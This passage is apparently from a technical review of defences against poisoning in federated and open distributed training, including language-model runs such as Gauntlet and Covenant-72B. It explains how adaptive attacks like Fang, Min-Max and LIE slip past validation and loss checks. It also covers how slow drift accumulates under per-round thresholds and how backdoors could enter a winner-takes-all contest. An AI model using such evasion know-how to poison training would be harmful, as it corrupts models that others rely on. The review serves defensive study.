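| Fashion-MNIST | 70.9 | 58.3 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 83.0 |
| SVHN | 19.8 | 18.9 | 30.8 | 43.1 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.8 | 12.2 | 29.1 | 22.1 | 73.3 |

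The paper's main claim is that SLVR outperforms existing methods "by up to 50%" under adaptive attacks. This figure is a rounded difference in test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The exact difference ranges from 44 points over the best existing method to 61 over the worst, but on MNIST, SLVR beat the best existing method by less than one point. With 20 malicious clients and 1,000 rounds, SLVR's worst-case accuracy was 97% on MNIST, 87% on Fashion-MNIST, 83% on SVHN and 72% on CIFAR-10.

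None of the competing methods measures whether an update improves the model. The results are therefore good evidence that testing accuracy works better than testing length or direction, but they do not show how much SLVR gains by using the clients' data. A comparison with a server that tests accuracy on the 10,000 public images would help show this, but Choi and colleagues do not report one. They also do not compare SLVR with FLShield or FedReview.

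The adaptive attack may also have been weaker against SLVR than against a limit on length. Each attacker looked for the largest step in the wrong direction that would still pass the defence. Against a limit on length, the attacker can calculate this step exactly. Against SLVR, it had to estimate its poisoned model's accuracy on its own data, and it accepted a step only if that accuracy ranked in the top half among the honest models. SLVR rejects only the bottom tenth, so an attacker that accepted larger steps might have done more damage.

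### What remains exposed

The tests were harsher on SLVR with poisoned validation data. They let each malicious client set its scores directly to +1 for fellow attackers and −1 for honest clients, even though real examples might not produce those scores. Choi and colleagues prove that no other manipulation of the validation data would help the attackers more, and they call the measured accuracy a lower bound on SLVR's robustness. That is fair for false validation data, but attackers who find better poisoned updates could push accuracy below the bound.

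The bound also depends on c. A wrong guess of c does the same harm as in ERR, LFR and Zeno, and a guess that is too low can also allow a dishonest majority on a committee.

Collusion between computing parties is more serious. With three parties, any two can combine their shares to recover every client's update and the validation examples, which are real training data. In ordinary federated learning, a dishonest server sees only updates and has to reconstruct the data from them, with mixed success. If the parties are independent, SLVR replaces this risk of a partial leak with a much smaller risk of a complete one, but three servers run by the same company would give little protection.

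Everyone also sees the merged global model after each round, and an attacker may be able to infer something about the clients' data from it. Choi and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest combining SLVR with differential privacy.

### Time and traffic

Choi and colleagues timed the computation on one laptop that ran all three computing parties and simulated the network between them. They used the weaker version of the protocol, in which dishonest parties still follow the rules, and ten validation examples per client. With 20 clients, two of them malicious, the figures were:

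| Model | Check | Time, local network | Time, wide-area network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (60,000 parameters) | Accuracy | 20 seconds | 2.9 minutes | 70 MB |
| LeNet-5 | Length | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 84 MB |
| ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) | Accuracy | 7 minutes | 58 minutes | 2,150 MB |
| ResNet-18 | Length | 6 minutes | 14 minutes | 9,584 MB |

Ranking the clients added less than half a minute. Zhao and colleagues needed 110 MB per round to send their testers a network with a similar design but fewer parameters.

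The accuracy check may take longer than the table suggests, because the times may be for testing one client's model rather than every client's. Choi and colleagues give the number of validation pairs as 2c + 1, which is five here and would be enough to test only one model. The times also grew by about two thirds when the number of clients went from 10 to 20, the same proportion by which the committee grew, from three members to five. If the times are for one model, testing all 20 on the same laptop over a wide-area network would take about 19 hours per round. On the same assumption, testing the 100 clients in the robustness experiments, with committees of 21, would take about 400 hours per round.

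Much of this work can run in parallel, since each model can be tested on each set of examples independently, and a data centre would be much faster than a laptop. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that SLVR is still computationally intensive with more clients or larger models. ResNet-18 is small by current standards, and language models can have thousands of times as many parameters.

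## Loss checks in open language-model training: Gauntlet and Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72.7 billion parameters, about 6,600 times as many as ResNet-18. A changing group of strangers trained it over the internet, and anyone with enough hardware could join without permission. A system called Gauntlet selected the updates to merge and set the payments for them, mainly by measuring how each update changed the loss.

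Open training of this kind avoids two difficulties that limited earlier performance checks. The training data are public web text, so they don't need to be kept private and validation examples are plentiful. The organisers assign each client its share of the data, so honest clients have similar data and the checks are unlikely to reject a specialist like the one in the FedVal example. But paying clients attracts people who want the money without doing the work.

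*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet and its first live run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens.

### One round of Gauntlet

1. Each client trains on its data and uploads a compressed update (a "pseudo-gradient") to its own cloud storage, where all the other participants can read it.
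2. A validator, which does the server's job of testing updates, runs cheap checks on many clients and measures the effect on the loss for a few.
3. The validator revises the clients' scores and publishes a list of the 15 highest.
4. Every client downloads those 15 updates and merges them by the same formula, so that all of them start the next round from the same global model.

A client can merge differently from step 4, but it then ends up with a different model, and its later updates score badly. In an earlier version the models could drift apart somewhat, and Lidin and colleagues had trouble telling whether a difference in loss came from the update or from the model it started from.

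### Scoring an update

The main test is Zeno's score without the size penalty:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the global model, Δ the client's update, D a random sample of the training data and β the step size.

One client's update is noisier than a merger of 15, and a long step along it is more likely to raise the loss. Lidin and colleagues therefore set β below the learning rate that they use for the merged update, which also made the rankings more consistent. (Their pseudocode uses the full learning rate.)

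Gauntlet keeps only the sign of each number in the update, both in this test and after merging, so every parameter moves the same distance, either up or down. The test therefore can't detect an update's overall size, because multiplying the whole update by 1,000 leaves its signs unchanged. Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates often receive poor loss scores, but that can't be true of an update whose numbers are all too large by the same factor. The merging step has to protect against those updates.

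### From scores to ranks

Raw scores can vary a lot from one round to the next, even for a client that works in the same way. This would matter less if the validator tested every client in every round, but in the 1.2-billion-parameter run it tested only five clients per round.

Here is an invented example:

| | Client A | Client B | Client C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in round 1 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
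| Score in round 2 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Client A does better than client B in both rounds. But if the validator tests only B and C in round 1, and only A and C in round 2, B's raw score of 0.012 is higher than A's 0.008.

Lidin and colleagues noticed that clients' ranking within a round was much more informative than their scores, and that clients who had processed more data tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore treats each round as a game between the clients it tests, and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games similar to chess's Elo. A client gains more from beating highly rated opponents, so two clients can get comparable ratings without being in the same test, as long as they have opponents in common.

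However, a ranking discards the size of the differences between scores. The last-place client's rating falls by the same amount whether its computer is slightly slower or its update would ruin the model. Lidin and colleagues argue that bad updates get highly negative scores, which let the system downgrade malicious clients quickly, but using only the ranking mostly removes this advantage.

The pseudocode appears to draw a separate random sample for each client. If so, some clients would rank higher merely because they got easier text, which would also weaken the comparison.

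### Did the client train on its own share?

Since every update is public, a lazy client could copy someone else's and upload it as its own. One person could also register several times and upload the same update from each account. Copies of a good update would get good loss scores.

To detect this, Gauntlet gives each client its own subset of the data in every round. The client may train on other data too, but it must include this subset. The validator measures the LossScore twice, on the assigned data and on random data, and keeps a running average of which was higher:

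μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(score on assigned data − score on random data)

The constant γ sets how slowly the average changes. A model usually improves most on the text it has just trained on, so an honest client's μ should be positive. If an honest client improves more on its assigned data in 80% of tests, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier's update has no connection with the copier's assigned data, so either result is equally likely and μ stays around zero.

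The client's overall score is μ times its OpenSkill rating, so a copier with an excellent rating still scores near zero.

This is a good way to catch free riders, and the validator needs only two further loss measurements per client. However, Lidin and colleagues give no figures for how often honest clients pass the check or how quickly it exposes copiers. The check also does little to detect sabotage, because a client that trains on both its assigned data and something harmful would still have a positive μ.

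### Cheap checks

Measuring the loss is slow, so Gauntlet also runs quick checks on a larger group of clients. It penalizes a client that uploads nothing, misses the time window or uses the wrong format.

Another check estimates whether the client has the current global model. The client sends two parameter values from each tensor (one of the blocks of numbers that make up the model). The validator averages the differences from its own values and divides the result by the learning rate. Each round moves every parameter by exactly the learning rate, so a client that is one round behind scores 1. A client that has only fallen behind must have missed more than three rounds to score above the limit of 3. It may be further behind than its score suggests, because later steps can cancel earlier ones. The client reports these values itself, so the check detects accidental faults better than deliberate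 misreporting.

Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so a client loses about three quarters of its score after five in a row. The validator includes the current top 15 in these checks every round, so a client that goes offline soon loses its place. If a client's μ is already negative, the penalty raises it, for example from −0.4 to −0.3.

### Payment as a deterrent

The validator converts the overall scores into shares of the payment:

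share = (score − lowest score)² / (sum of the same quantity over all clients)

With five clients and invented scores, the payments are:

| Client | Score | Score above the lowest | Squared | Share of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 | 196 | 48% |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 144 | 35% |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 64 | 16% |
| 4 (copier) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1% |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The copier still earns a little because client 5 did worse. Squaring makes this income very small and discourages people from splitting their hardware between several accounts. Ten equal accounts that each score one point above the lowest have a combined weight of 10. A single account with all the hardware earns more if it scores more than √10 (about 3.2) points above the lowest.

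Payment gives selfish clients a reason to be honest, and clients in general a reason to process more data or tune their settings. It does much less to deter someone who wants to damage the model, such as the commercial competitor Fang and colleagues considered. Such an attacker still has to do enough useful work to get into the top 15, which makes an attack more expensive, but the pay covers part of that expense. The threat of losing future income also weakens towards the end of a run.

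Bittensor can base payments on the combined judgements of several validators, who put tokens at risk and face penalties for dishonest or faulty work. Gauntlet was less decentralised, because the validator with the most tokens at stake chose the 15 clients and supplied the official copy of the model. If dishonest, that validator could do more harm than any client.

### Merging, and the gaps that remain

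Gauntlet gives each of the 15 chosen updates equal weight and ignores the rest. The validator measured the loss for only five clients per round, so at least 10 of the 15 merged updates had not passed a loss test in that round and were chosen based on their clients' past records.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client may misbehave in a way that the scores do not reflect, or may send a harmful update before the validator has downgraded the client. They give the example of an update so large that including it just once disrupts the merger.

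The second gap may last for more than one round. If 25 clients take part and a trusted one starts sending harmful updates, it has a one in five chance of a loss test in each round. It therefore waits five rounds on average for its first test, and has an 11% chance of getting through ten rounds without one. One bad result may also not remove it from the top 15, because its rating and μ both depend on earlier rounds.

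To limit the damage, Gauntlet scales every update to the same length before merging. Suppose each update is a single number, and 14 honest clients send +1 while a malicious client sends −100. Without scaling, the sum is −86 and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Scaling turns the −100 into −1, so the sum becomes +13 and the parameter moves in the right direction. The final sign step also prevents any parameter from moving further than usual in a single round, whatever clients upload.

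Scaling is a reasonable precaution here because honest clients have similar data, so their updates should be of similar length. With non-IID data, it could change how much influence unusual clients have. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of malicious or faulty clients in practice, though they give no measurements of this. They also report that it did not slow down a simulation in which every client cooperated. They decided against more sophisticated robust aggregation rules because many add a lot of computation or slow training.

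### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The run lasted 20,000 rounds and used FineWebEdu, a collection of educational web pages. Clients received a basic training script that processed about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per round. They could modify the script, and a single H100 graphics processor could process more tokens than that in a round.

The baseline was ordinary centralised training with AdamW, a standard optimizer, for the same number of steps. It used 15 clients that each processed exactly 400,000 tokens per round. The models' scores on three multiple-choice tests, in percent, were:

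| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet run | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW baseline | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The differences are too small to be meaningful, so the open run performed about as well per round as the baseline. Its loss fell faster than the baseline's in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that payment led clients to process more data or improve their methods.

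That may be right, but nobody knows how much data the clients used. If it was 200 billion tokens, the open run needed two thirds more data than the baseline to reach the same scores. The comparison also doesn't show how much Gauntlet's checks contributed, since there was no open run without them.

### What Covenant-72B changed

The larger run used the same basic checks. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe several changes:

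- **More training between uploads.** Each client took 30 training steps per round and uploaded the total change. The 1.2-billion-parameter run had used a method that uploads after every step.
- **Stronger compression.** In every block of 4,096 parameters, a client sent only the 64 largest changes and rounded each to two bits. It saved the rest and added them to later updates. This made uploads 146 times smaller, or about 2 GB each.
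- **A different length limit.** The system scaled updates relative to the median length in the round, so that no single client could dominate.
- **Up to 20 merged updates** per round instead of 15.

The merging formula in the new report is a plain average with no sign step. If the run followed it exactly, there was no longer a fixed limit on how far a parameter could move in one round, so the limit on update length mattered more. With 17 clients sending updates of equal length, each contributes about 6% of the merged update.

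Each client needed at least eight B200 graphics processors, expensive data-centre chips. This requirement alone excludes most casual saboteurs. At least 70 different participants contributed during the run, and the true number may be higher because the researchers counted account numbers, which can change hands.

The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. These are its scores before any fine-tuning for conversation, along with those of three other models:

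| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |

LLM360 K2 and LLaMA-2-70B come from conventional data centres. INTELLECT-1 is an earlier model trained over the internet, but only by approved participants.

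Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two data-centre models, a considerable achievement for a training run that anyone could join. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, it trailed both models until the final 14.2 billion tokens of training raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1 and put it ahead. Those tokens were higher-quality data, about a quarter of it instructions.

Clark, an outside commentator, calls the run a meaningful success for distributed training in *ImportAI 449*, but considers the model rather old-fashioned for 2026. He estimates that about 160 chips trained it, while the most advanced models use tens or hundreds of thousands. He assesses scale and performance but doesn't address security.

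### How many updates were left out

On average, 24.4 clients submitted an update each round, and the system merged 16.9 of those updates. Over the run's roughly 6,200 rounds, clients submitted about 150,000 updates, and the system left out about 46,000.

Lidin and colleagues mention failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons for excluding updates, but do not count how many were excluded for each, so it would be wrong to call these 46,000 updates detected attacks. Some were probably fine, because the organisers deliberately kept slightly more clients active than they needed so that a replacement was ready whenever one dropped out.

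If 24.4 clients had taken part in every round, the limit of 20 would account for 4.4 of the 7.5 exclusions, and the other 3.1 would have some other cause. Participation varied, so the number of exclusions caused by the limit is unknown. Without that number, nobody can calculate a false positive rate or tell whether Gauntlet stopped any malicious clients.

### The cost of testing a very large model

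Storing Covenant-72B takes about 145 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, but testing an update takes much less computation than producing one. In each round, a client trained on 30 batches of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, or 11.8 million tokens in total. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as measuring the loss on it.

Lidin and colleagues do not state how much text the validator used. It needs four measurements per client (before and after the update, on assigned and on random data). If each measurement used 100 sequences, the four would cover about 0.8 million tokens and take about 2% of the computation that the client spent on training.

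On this assumption, a validator with the same hardware as one client could test all 24 clients' updates in about 11 minutes, plus the time to download the 48 GB. A round included 20 minutes of training, so testing every client would have been barely feasible. Testing five would take a little over two minutes. Sparse evaluation saves a moderate amount of time at this scale, but becomes essential if hundreds of clients join.

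The 2% does not depend on the size of the model, because training time and testing time both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. This is a big advantage over SLVR, which must run the same kind of test on secret-shared numbers. Gauntlet avoids that only because its participants make their updates public.

### What the live runs can prove

The two runs are good evidence that an open system with these checks can train a useful model while paying strangers to contribute. Nobody knows whether either run faced a serious attack, so we can't conclude much about how well the checks work against one.

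Neither paper describes an experiment with malicious clients. The closest is a simulation of three clients in the Gauntlet paper. One trained on the usual 400,000 tokens per round, one trained on 800,000, and one missed three rounds early on and then continued with an outdated model. Loss scores fluctuated from step to step, but the ratings soon ranked the three correctly. This usefully supports the rating system, though a client with an outdated model is much easier to catch than one that tries to avoid detection.

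The live runs also had no attack-free copy for comparison. Late in the Covenant-72B run, for example, the loss and several other measures stopped improving, so the researchers reduced the step size for merged updates from 1 to 0.65. Such plateaus are common in ordinary training, and there is no particular reason to suspect an attack, but the published results cannot rule one out.

The people who report these results also built and ran the system, and some had a stake in its success. Jacob Steeves, one of Gauntlet's designers, co-founded Bittensor. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research agenda by other researchers, cites Gauntlet as an example of how to reward useful work and penalize harmful updates, but does not test it. It lists credit assignment that withstands malicious participants as a problem for future research.

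Neither good benchmark scores nor the LossScore can rule out targeted poisoning, because errors on a few chosen inputs would hardly affect either.

### Repeating the work instead of scoring it

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes another training system on Bittensor that checks clients differently. The system splits the model by layers, so each client holds only a part. A validator picks a client at random, repeats some of its work and compares the results. Clients are paid for the amount of work they complete, and do not know when a validator is watching them.

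Repeating part of a client's training can, in principle, expose a harmful change that has no visible effect on the loss, if the change occurs in the part the validator repeats and exceeds the tolerance for small differences. But the repetition takes as much computation as the original training of that part. Clients also have to follow the prescribed method exactly, so unlike in Gauntlet, they cannot earn more by finding a better one.

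Quinque and colleagues also propose a loss-based check called CLASP. Each piece of text takes a random route through the layers, with one client handling it at each layer. The system records the loss at the end of each route and averages the losses for each client. A client that corrupts its results will have a higher average loss. Honest clients in the same layer will have a slightly lower loss than average, because text that passes through them avoids the malicious client.

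They tested this only in a toy model with five layers of five clients. Honest routes had an average loss of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a malicious client on the route raised both by 10%. The malicious clients stood out clearly, but this follows almost directly from the assumed increase, because 0.45 is more than twice the standard deviation and averaging over many pieces of text makes the difference unmistakable. The test did not cover attackers that keep the loss normal. CLASP was not part of IOTA's first release.

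### The dispute over who controls payment

Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor a month after publishing its results. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced the departure on 9 April 2026 and accused Steeves of keeping control over a network that was supposed to have no central authority. Among other things, Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's part of the network. Steeves replied that he has no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

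Whoever is right, the dispute matters for security because Gauntlet relies on payment to keep selfish clients honest. If one person can stop the payments, they can remove that incentive.

Within days, Steeves had replaced Gauntlet on that part of the network with a contest called Teutonic. The details come from *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, an article in TAO Daily, a newsletter that strongly favours Bittensor. Participants submit whole models, and validators measure each model's loss on 10,000 samples. A participant whose model has a lower loss than the current leader's takes the lead and receives all the payments until someone else does better. The first model had 0.9 billion parameters, and the lead had changed 11 times after 372 evaluations.

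Steeves said that the old mechanism, which he had originally written, "is limited and won't work". He complained that it forced everyone to use the same hardware and left little room for improvement. He did not mention poisoning.

In the new winner-takes-all contest, an upload that makes the model worse in general should lose, so untargeted poisoning becomes difficult as long as the samples are representative and participants cannot train on them. Targeted poisoning may become more dangerous, because the contest does no averaging and a backdoor in the winning model would enter the global model at full strength. In Covenant-72B, the system averaged each update with about 16 others, which would dilute a backdoor from a single client.

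## Damage too small to see in one round: PoCQ and tracking over time

In a performance check, the server compares the performance of an upload or a merged model with a threshold in a single round. The threshold has to allow for sampling error and differences between honest clients, so some harmful uploads will pass. Their effects add up when several clients send them or one client sends them over many rounds.

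### A 90% rule over five rounds

The acceptance rule in *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) makes this easy to calculate. In each round, the server tests the merged model instead of the separate uploads. It accepts the model if every accuracy score is at least 90% of the previous round's and a related loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it keeps the old model.

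Suppose the accuracy is 0.90 and then falls each round by as much as the rule allows. The second column shows what would happen if the server instead compared each new model with the best one so far:

| Round | Lowest accuracy accepted, compared with the previous round | Lowest accuracy accepted, compared with the best model so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
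| 4 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The accuracy falls to 0.53 without the server rejecting any model, because each damaged model becomes the standard for the next one. A stricter limit only slows the decline. If the server required 99% of the previous score, the same fall would take about 52 rounds.

Comparing with the best past model stops this, but it does not protect a model that is still improving. If the attack starts when the best accuracy is 0.60, the attackers can hold the model at 0.54 for the rest of the run, even if honest training would have reached 0.90. Rolling back the global model failed against constant attacks for much the same reason. Comparing with the best past model can also cause false alarms, since the current model may be unable to match an old record once the clients' data have changed.

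Zizzo and colleagues knew that their rule had this weakness. They assumed that attackers join rounds at random and so cannot coordinate over several of them, and they described the rule as a baseline for better filters. The assumption is reasonable for their experiments, in which 175 of 500 clients were malicious and the server picked five per round. Malicious clients have a majority in about 23% of such rounds, and the chance that they have a majority in all of five given consecutive rounds is about 1 in 1,400. Rounds with an honest majority can also repair some of the damage. The assumption is much less safe in an open system like Gauntlet, where a client can take part for as long as it keeps its place.

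### Noise cancels, but a consistent error does not

Honest updates are noisy because each client trains on a limited number of examples. Averaging removes much of this noise, but not an error that several clients share.

In an invented example, 100 clients send updates for a single parameter. Honest updates vary around the right value with a standard deviation of 1, and the updates from 20 malicious clients are off by 0.5 in the same direction. None of the 20 looks unusual, and together they shift the average by 0.1, which is no more than the noise in the average (1/√100). But after 100 rounds the shifts add up to 10, while the noise typically adds up to about 1 because it is as often positive as negative.

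Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a large class of aggregation rules cannot avoid this problem. The class contains every rule whose result would stay the same if the clients swapped names in each round, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For any such rule, there is a simple (strongly convex) learning problem on which the final loss stays above the optimum by at least the order of

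δσ²/μ

where δ is the malicious share of the clients, σ² the variance of honest updates and μ a measure of how sharply the loss curves. More rounds of training do not help.

The proof does not cover a server with its own validation examples, because these give it information that does not come from the clients. But such a server has a similar problem if the harm in each round is below its detection threshold.

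Karimireddy and colleagues propose using each client's history. Every client sends a running average of its updates (its "momentum") instead of the latest one. If the average gives the newest update a weight of 0.1, the noise in the example falls from 1 to about 0.23. An error of 0.5 is then more than two standard deviations from the honest average, so a robust aggregation rule is more likely to exclude it.

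This only works if the same clients are malicious throughout. If the malicious group can change every round, the lower bound applies even to methods with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker can't keep returning under new names. Registration doesn't help if an attacker gains control of different registered clients at different times. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulated this with three clients over 3,000 rounds, in which the malicious client's identity changed 45, 90 or 999 times. The error stopped falling before it reached the optimum, whatever the momentum setting.

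### VBFL: comparing an upload with the validator's own model

Some systems have no central server, and the clients test one another's uploads and record the results on a blockchain. Chen, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus*, built one called VBFL. In their experiments with 20 clients, 12 trained in each round, five acted as validators and three compiled the votes. Each validator:

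1. trains the previous global model for one pass over its own data
2. measures the accuracy of the result on its own test set
3. measures the accuracy of every upload on the same test set
4. votes against an upload if it scores more than 8 percentage points lower than the validator's own model.

The clients merge every upload that has at least as many votes for it as against it. They exclude a client altogether if its uploads fail in six consecutive rounds.

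Chen and colleagues first tried comparing each upload with the previous global model. This did not work because single models tend to score lower than merged ones, so even honest uploads scored far below the global model. The validator's own model is a fairer comparison because it is produced in the same way as an honest upload.

The 8-point threshold is harder to defend. Chen and colleagues chose it from the logs of 30 rounds in which they knew which clients were malicious, and they acknowledge that real validators could not do this. It also suits the attack they tested, which was heavy random noise. A subtler upload could be 7 points worse than the validator's model in every round and still pass.

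With three of 20 clients adding noise, VBFL reached 87% accuracy on MNIST, compared with about 12% without a defence. This was roughly 10 points below a run without attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing data of the three malicious clients. That is doubtful, because the clients had random shares of the same data, and losing 15% of it at random should make little difference. More likely, some noisy uploads scored within 8 points and were accepted.

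### PoCQ's comparison of three systems

*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) compares VBFL with two other decentralised systems. One is LBFL, in which a committee briefly retrains each uploaded model and scores it. The score also depends on the amounts of data and training the client reports, which nobody can verify.

The other was their own system, PoCQ (Proof of Contribution Quality), which uses no validation data. Each client sends its update to between four and six others. These compare it with the median of the other updates they hold, and reject it in either of two cases:

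- in at least two of the model's four layers, the change is more than 2.5 times the median size or less than a tenth of it
- the update as a whole points against the median direction.

Validators publish their measurements with their votes, so other clients can check most of the calculation. The comparison takes 125 milliseconds per validator per round, compared with 1,530 milliseconds for VBFL.

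The three systems trained a classifier on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colon tissue in nine classes. Four of the 20 clients were malicious throughout the 50 rounds, and data was moderately non-IID across clients (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5). Two of the five attacks were the familiar ones of adding noise and reversing updates.

The other three attacks were designed to get past defences. Without a defence, Min-Max, from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 study, lowered final accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. The Fang attack, from the 2020 study that introduced ERR and LFR, lowered it by 0.8 points. LIE, short for "a little is enough", lowered it by 0.6 points. Abed and colleagues gave these attackers all of the honest updates in each round, which is more than a real attacker would see under PoCQ.

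These are the shares of malicious and honest updates that each system kept out of the global model:

| Attack | Malicious: VBFL | Malicious: LBFL | Malicious: PoCQ | Honest: VBFL | Honest: LBFL | Honest: PoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 10.4% | 80.8% | 0.5% |
| Added noise | 51.1% | 91.8% | 93.0% | 4.9% | 77.3% | 0.3% |
| Reversed updates | 68.6% | 92.3% | 91.0% | 7.8% | 79.1% | 0% |
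| Min-Max | 25.0% | 96.4% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 77.8% | 0.7% |
| Fang | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 10.1% | 75.8% | 4.6% |
| LIE | 0% | 7.7% | 0% | 7.8% | 72.6% | 0.1% |

VBFL caught about half of the noisy updates and two thirds of the reversed ones, but none from the Fang attack or LIE. PoCQ did much better against the two crude attacks but still caught almost none of the subtle ones. LIE updates were closer to the consensus direction than honest updates were (an average cosine similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.23).

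LBFL's high detection rates mean little because it also rejected about three quarters of honest updates. Under the Fang attack, it rejected 76% of honest updates and no malicious ones, so about half of the updates it merged were malicious.

Training stalled when VBFL and LBFL used their published thresholds on non-IID data. Each validator compares uploads with its own model, which fits its own mix of classes, so most honest uploads look poor by comparison. Abed and colleagues therefore gave both systems the loosest threshold at which they would still train. They call this a concession, which is fair with regard to false positives. However, a looser threshold also lets more malicious updates through, so VBFL's detection rates might have been higher at a stricter one.

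On IID data, VBFL with its published setting rejected 40% of honest updates even when there were no attackers. It also caught none of the noisy updates. According to Abed and colleagues, it missed them because its validators retrain each upload before measuring it, and with representative data a single pass repairs the noise. Chen and colleagues describe this retraining in their introduction, but in their detailed procedure the validator trains only its own model and tests the uploads as they are. The VBFL results in *PoCQ* may therefore apply to only one of these two versions of VBFL.

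### How much the missed attacks cost

A missed attack matters only as much as the harm it does. Abed and colleagues also report the accuracy of each global model, averaged over the last ten rounds, so it is possible to calculate how much each attack took away. These are the losses on non-IID data, in percentage points, relative to the same system without an attack:

| Attack | No defence | VBFL | LBFL | PoCQ |
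|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reversed updates | 9.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Min-Max | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Fang | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| LIE | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 0.9 |

The two attacks that VBFL failed to detect at all each lowered its accuracy by less than one point. They each lowered PoCQ's accuracy by about one point, slightly more than they lowered the accuracy of a system with no defence. The reversed updates were the only attack that seriously harmed the undefended model, and both VBFL and PoCQ prevented most of that damage. LBFL's defence itself reduced accuracy the most. With no attackers, LBFL reached 71.0%, compared with 77.6% for PoCQ and for plain averaging, because it discarded so many honest updates.

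Most of these losses are too small to interpret. Abed and colleagues also tested PoCQ against noise at an eighth of the usual strength. PoCQ caught 2% of these updates, and accuracy was 74.7%, about three points lower than without an attack and two points lower than under the stronger noise. They say that averaging absorbs such weak attacks and leaves little to defend against, but that doesn't explain the three-point drop. If the weak noise was harmless, accuracy must vary by about three points from run to run, and only the 9.6-point loss in the table is clearly more than chance.

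The subtle attacks are not always mild. The Fang attack did much more damage in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests on CIFAR-10. Damage also depends on the share of clients that are malicious. In one test of PoCQ, the four Fang attackers had six accomplices who voted against every update they judged. The other clients caught and removed all six, but PoCQ also suspended four honest clients, leaving the Fang attackers with four of the ten remaining places. Accuracy fell to 67.7%, about ten points below normal.

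Some of that fall was probably due to lost data, since only six honest clients were left. It still illustrates how harm can accumulate over clients. The removals and suspensions doubled the four attackers' share of the average, so none of them had to send anything worse than before to do more damage.

### Why a record of verdicts is not enough

PoCQ tracks each client's history with a reputation that starts at 0.5. After every round, the reputation moves a tenth of the way towards +1 if the client's update was accepted, or towards −1 if it was rejected. The system suspends a client whose reputation falls below 0.1, at first for five rounds and then for longer each time.

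Three rejections in a row are enough to suspend a client, because they lower its reputation from 0.5 to 0.35, then 0.22, then 0.09. But a client that fails in only 7.5% of rounds, as the Fang attackers did, will have an average reputation of about 0.85. The history contains only verdicts, so harm too small for the single-round test to detect is never recorded.

Across the five attacks on non-IID data, most of the clients PoCQ suspended were malicious. It suspended 8 of 20 malicious clients and 4 of 80 honest ones, while VBFL excluded 12 malicious and 25 honest clients, and LBFL excluded 12 malicious and 42 honest. Abed and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether each client's updates are consistent over time.

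### attestedFL: is this client still learning?

An earlier system already worked along these lines. Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, argue that an honest client should make visible progress over many rounds, while a client that invents its updates will not. Their system, attestedFL, compares each client mainly with its own past. A client must pass three tests before the server merges its model:

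- **Distance.** The client's model should get closer to the global model as training goes on. The server measures how fast the distance shrinks and looks for clients whose rate is far from the average.
- **Direction.** Successive models from the same client should become more alike. The server measures the angle between their output layers. In one experiment, the cosine similarity for honest clients was between 0.95 and 1, while an attacker's was scattered between 0 and 1.
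- **Error.** The client's error on a small validation set should not keep rising from one upload to the next.

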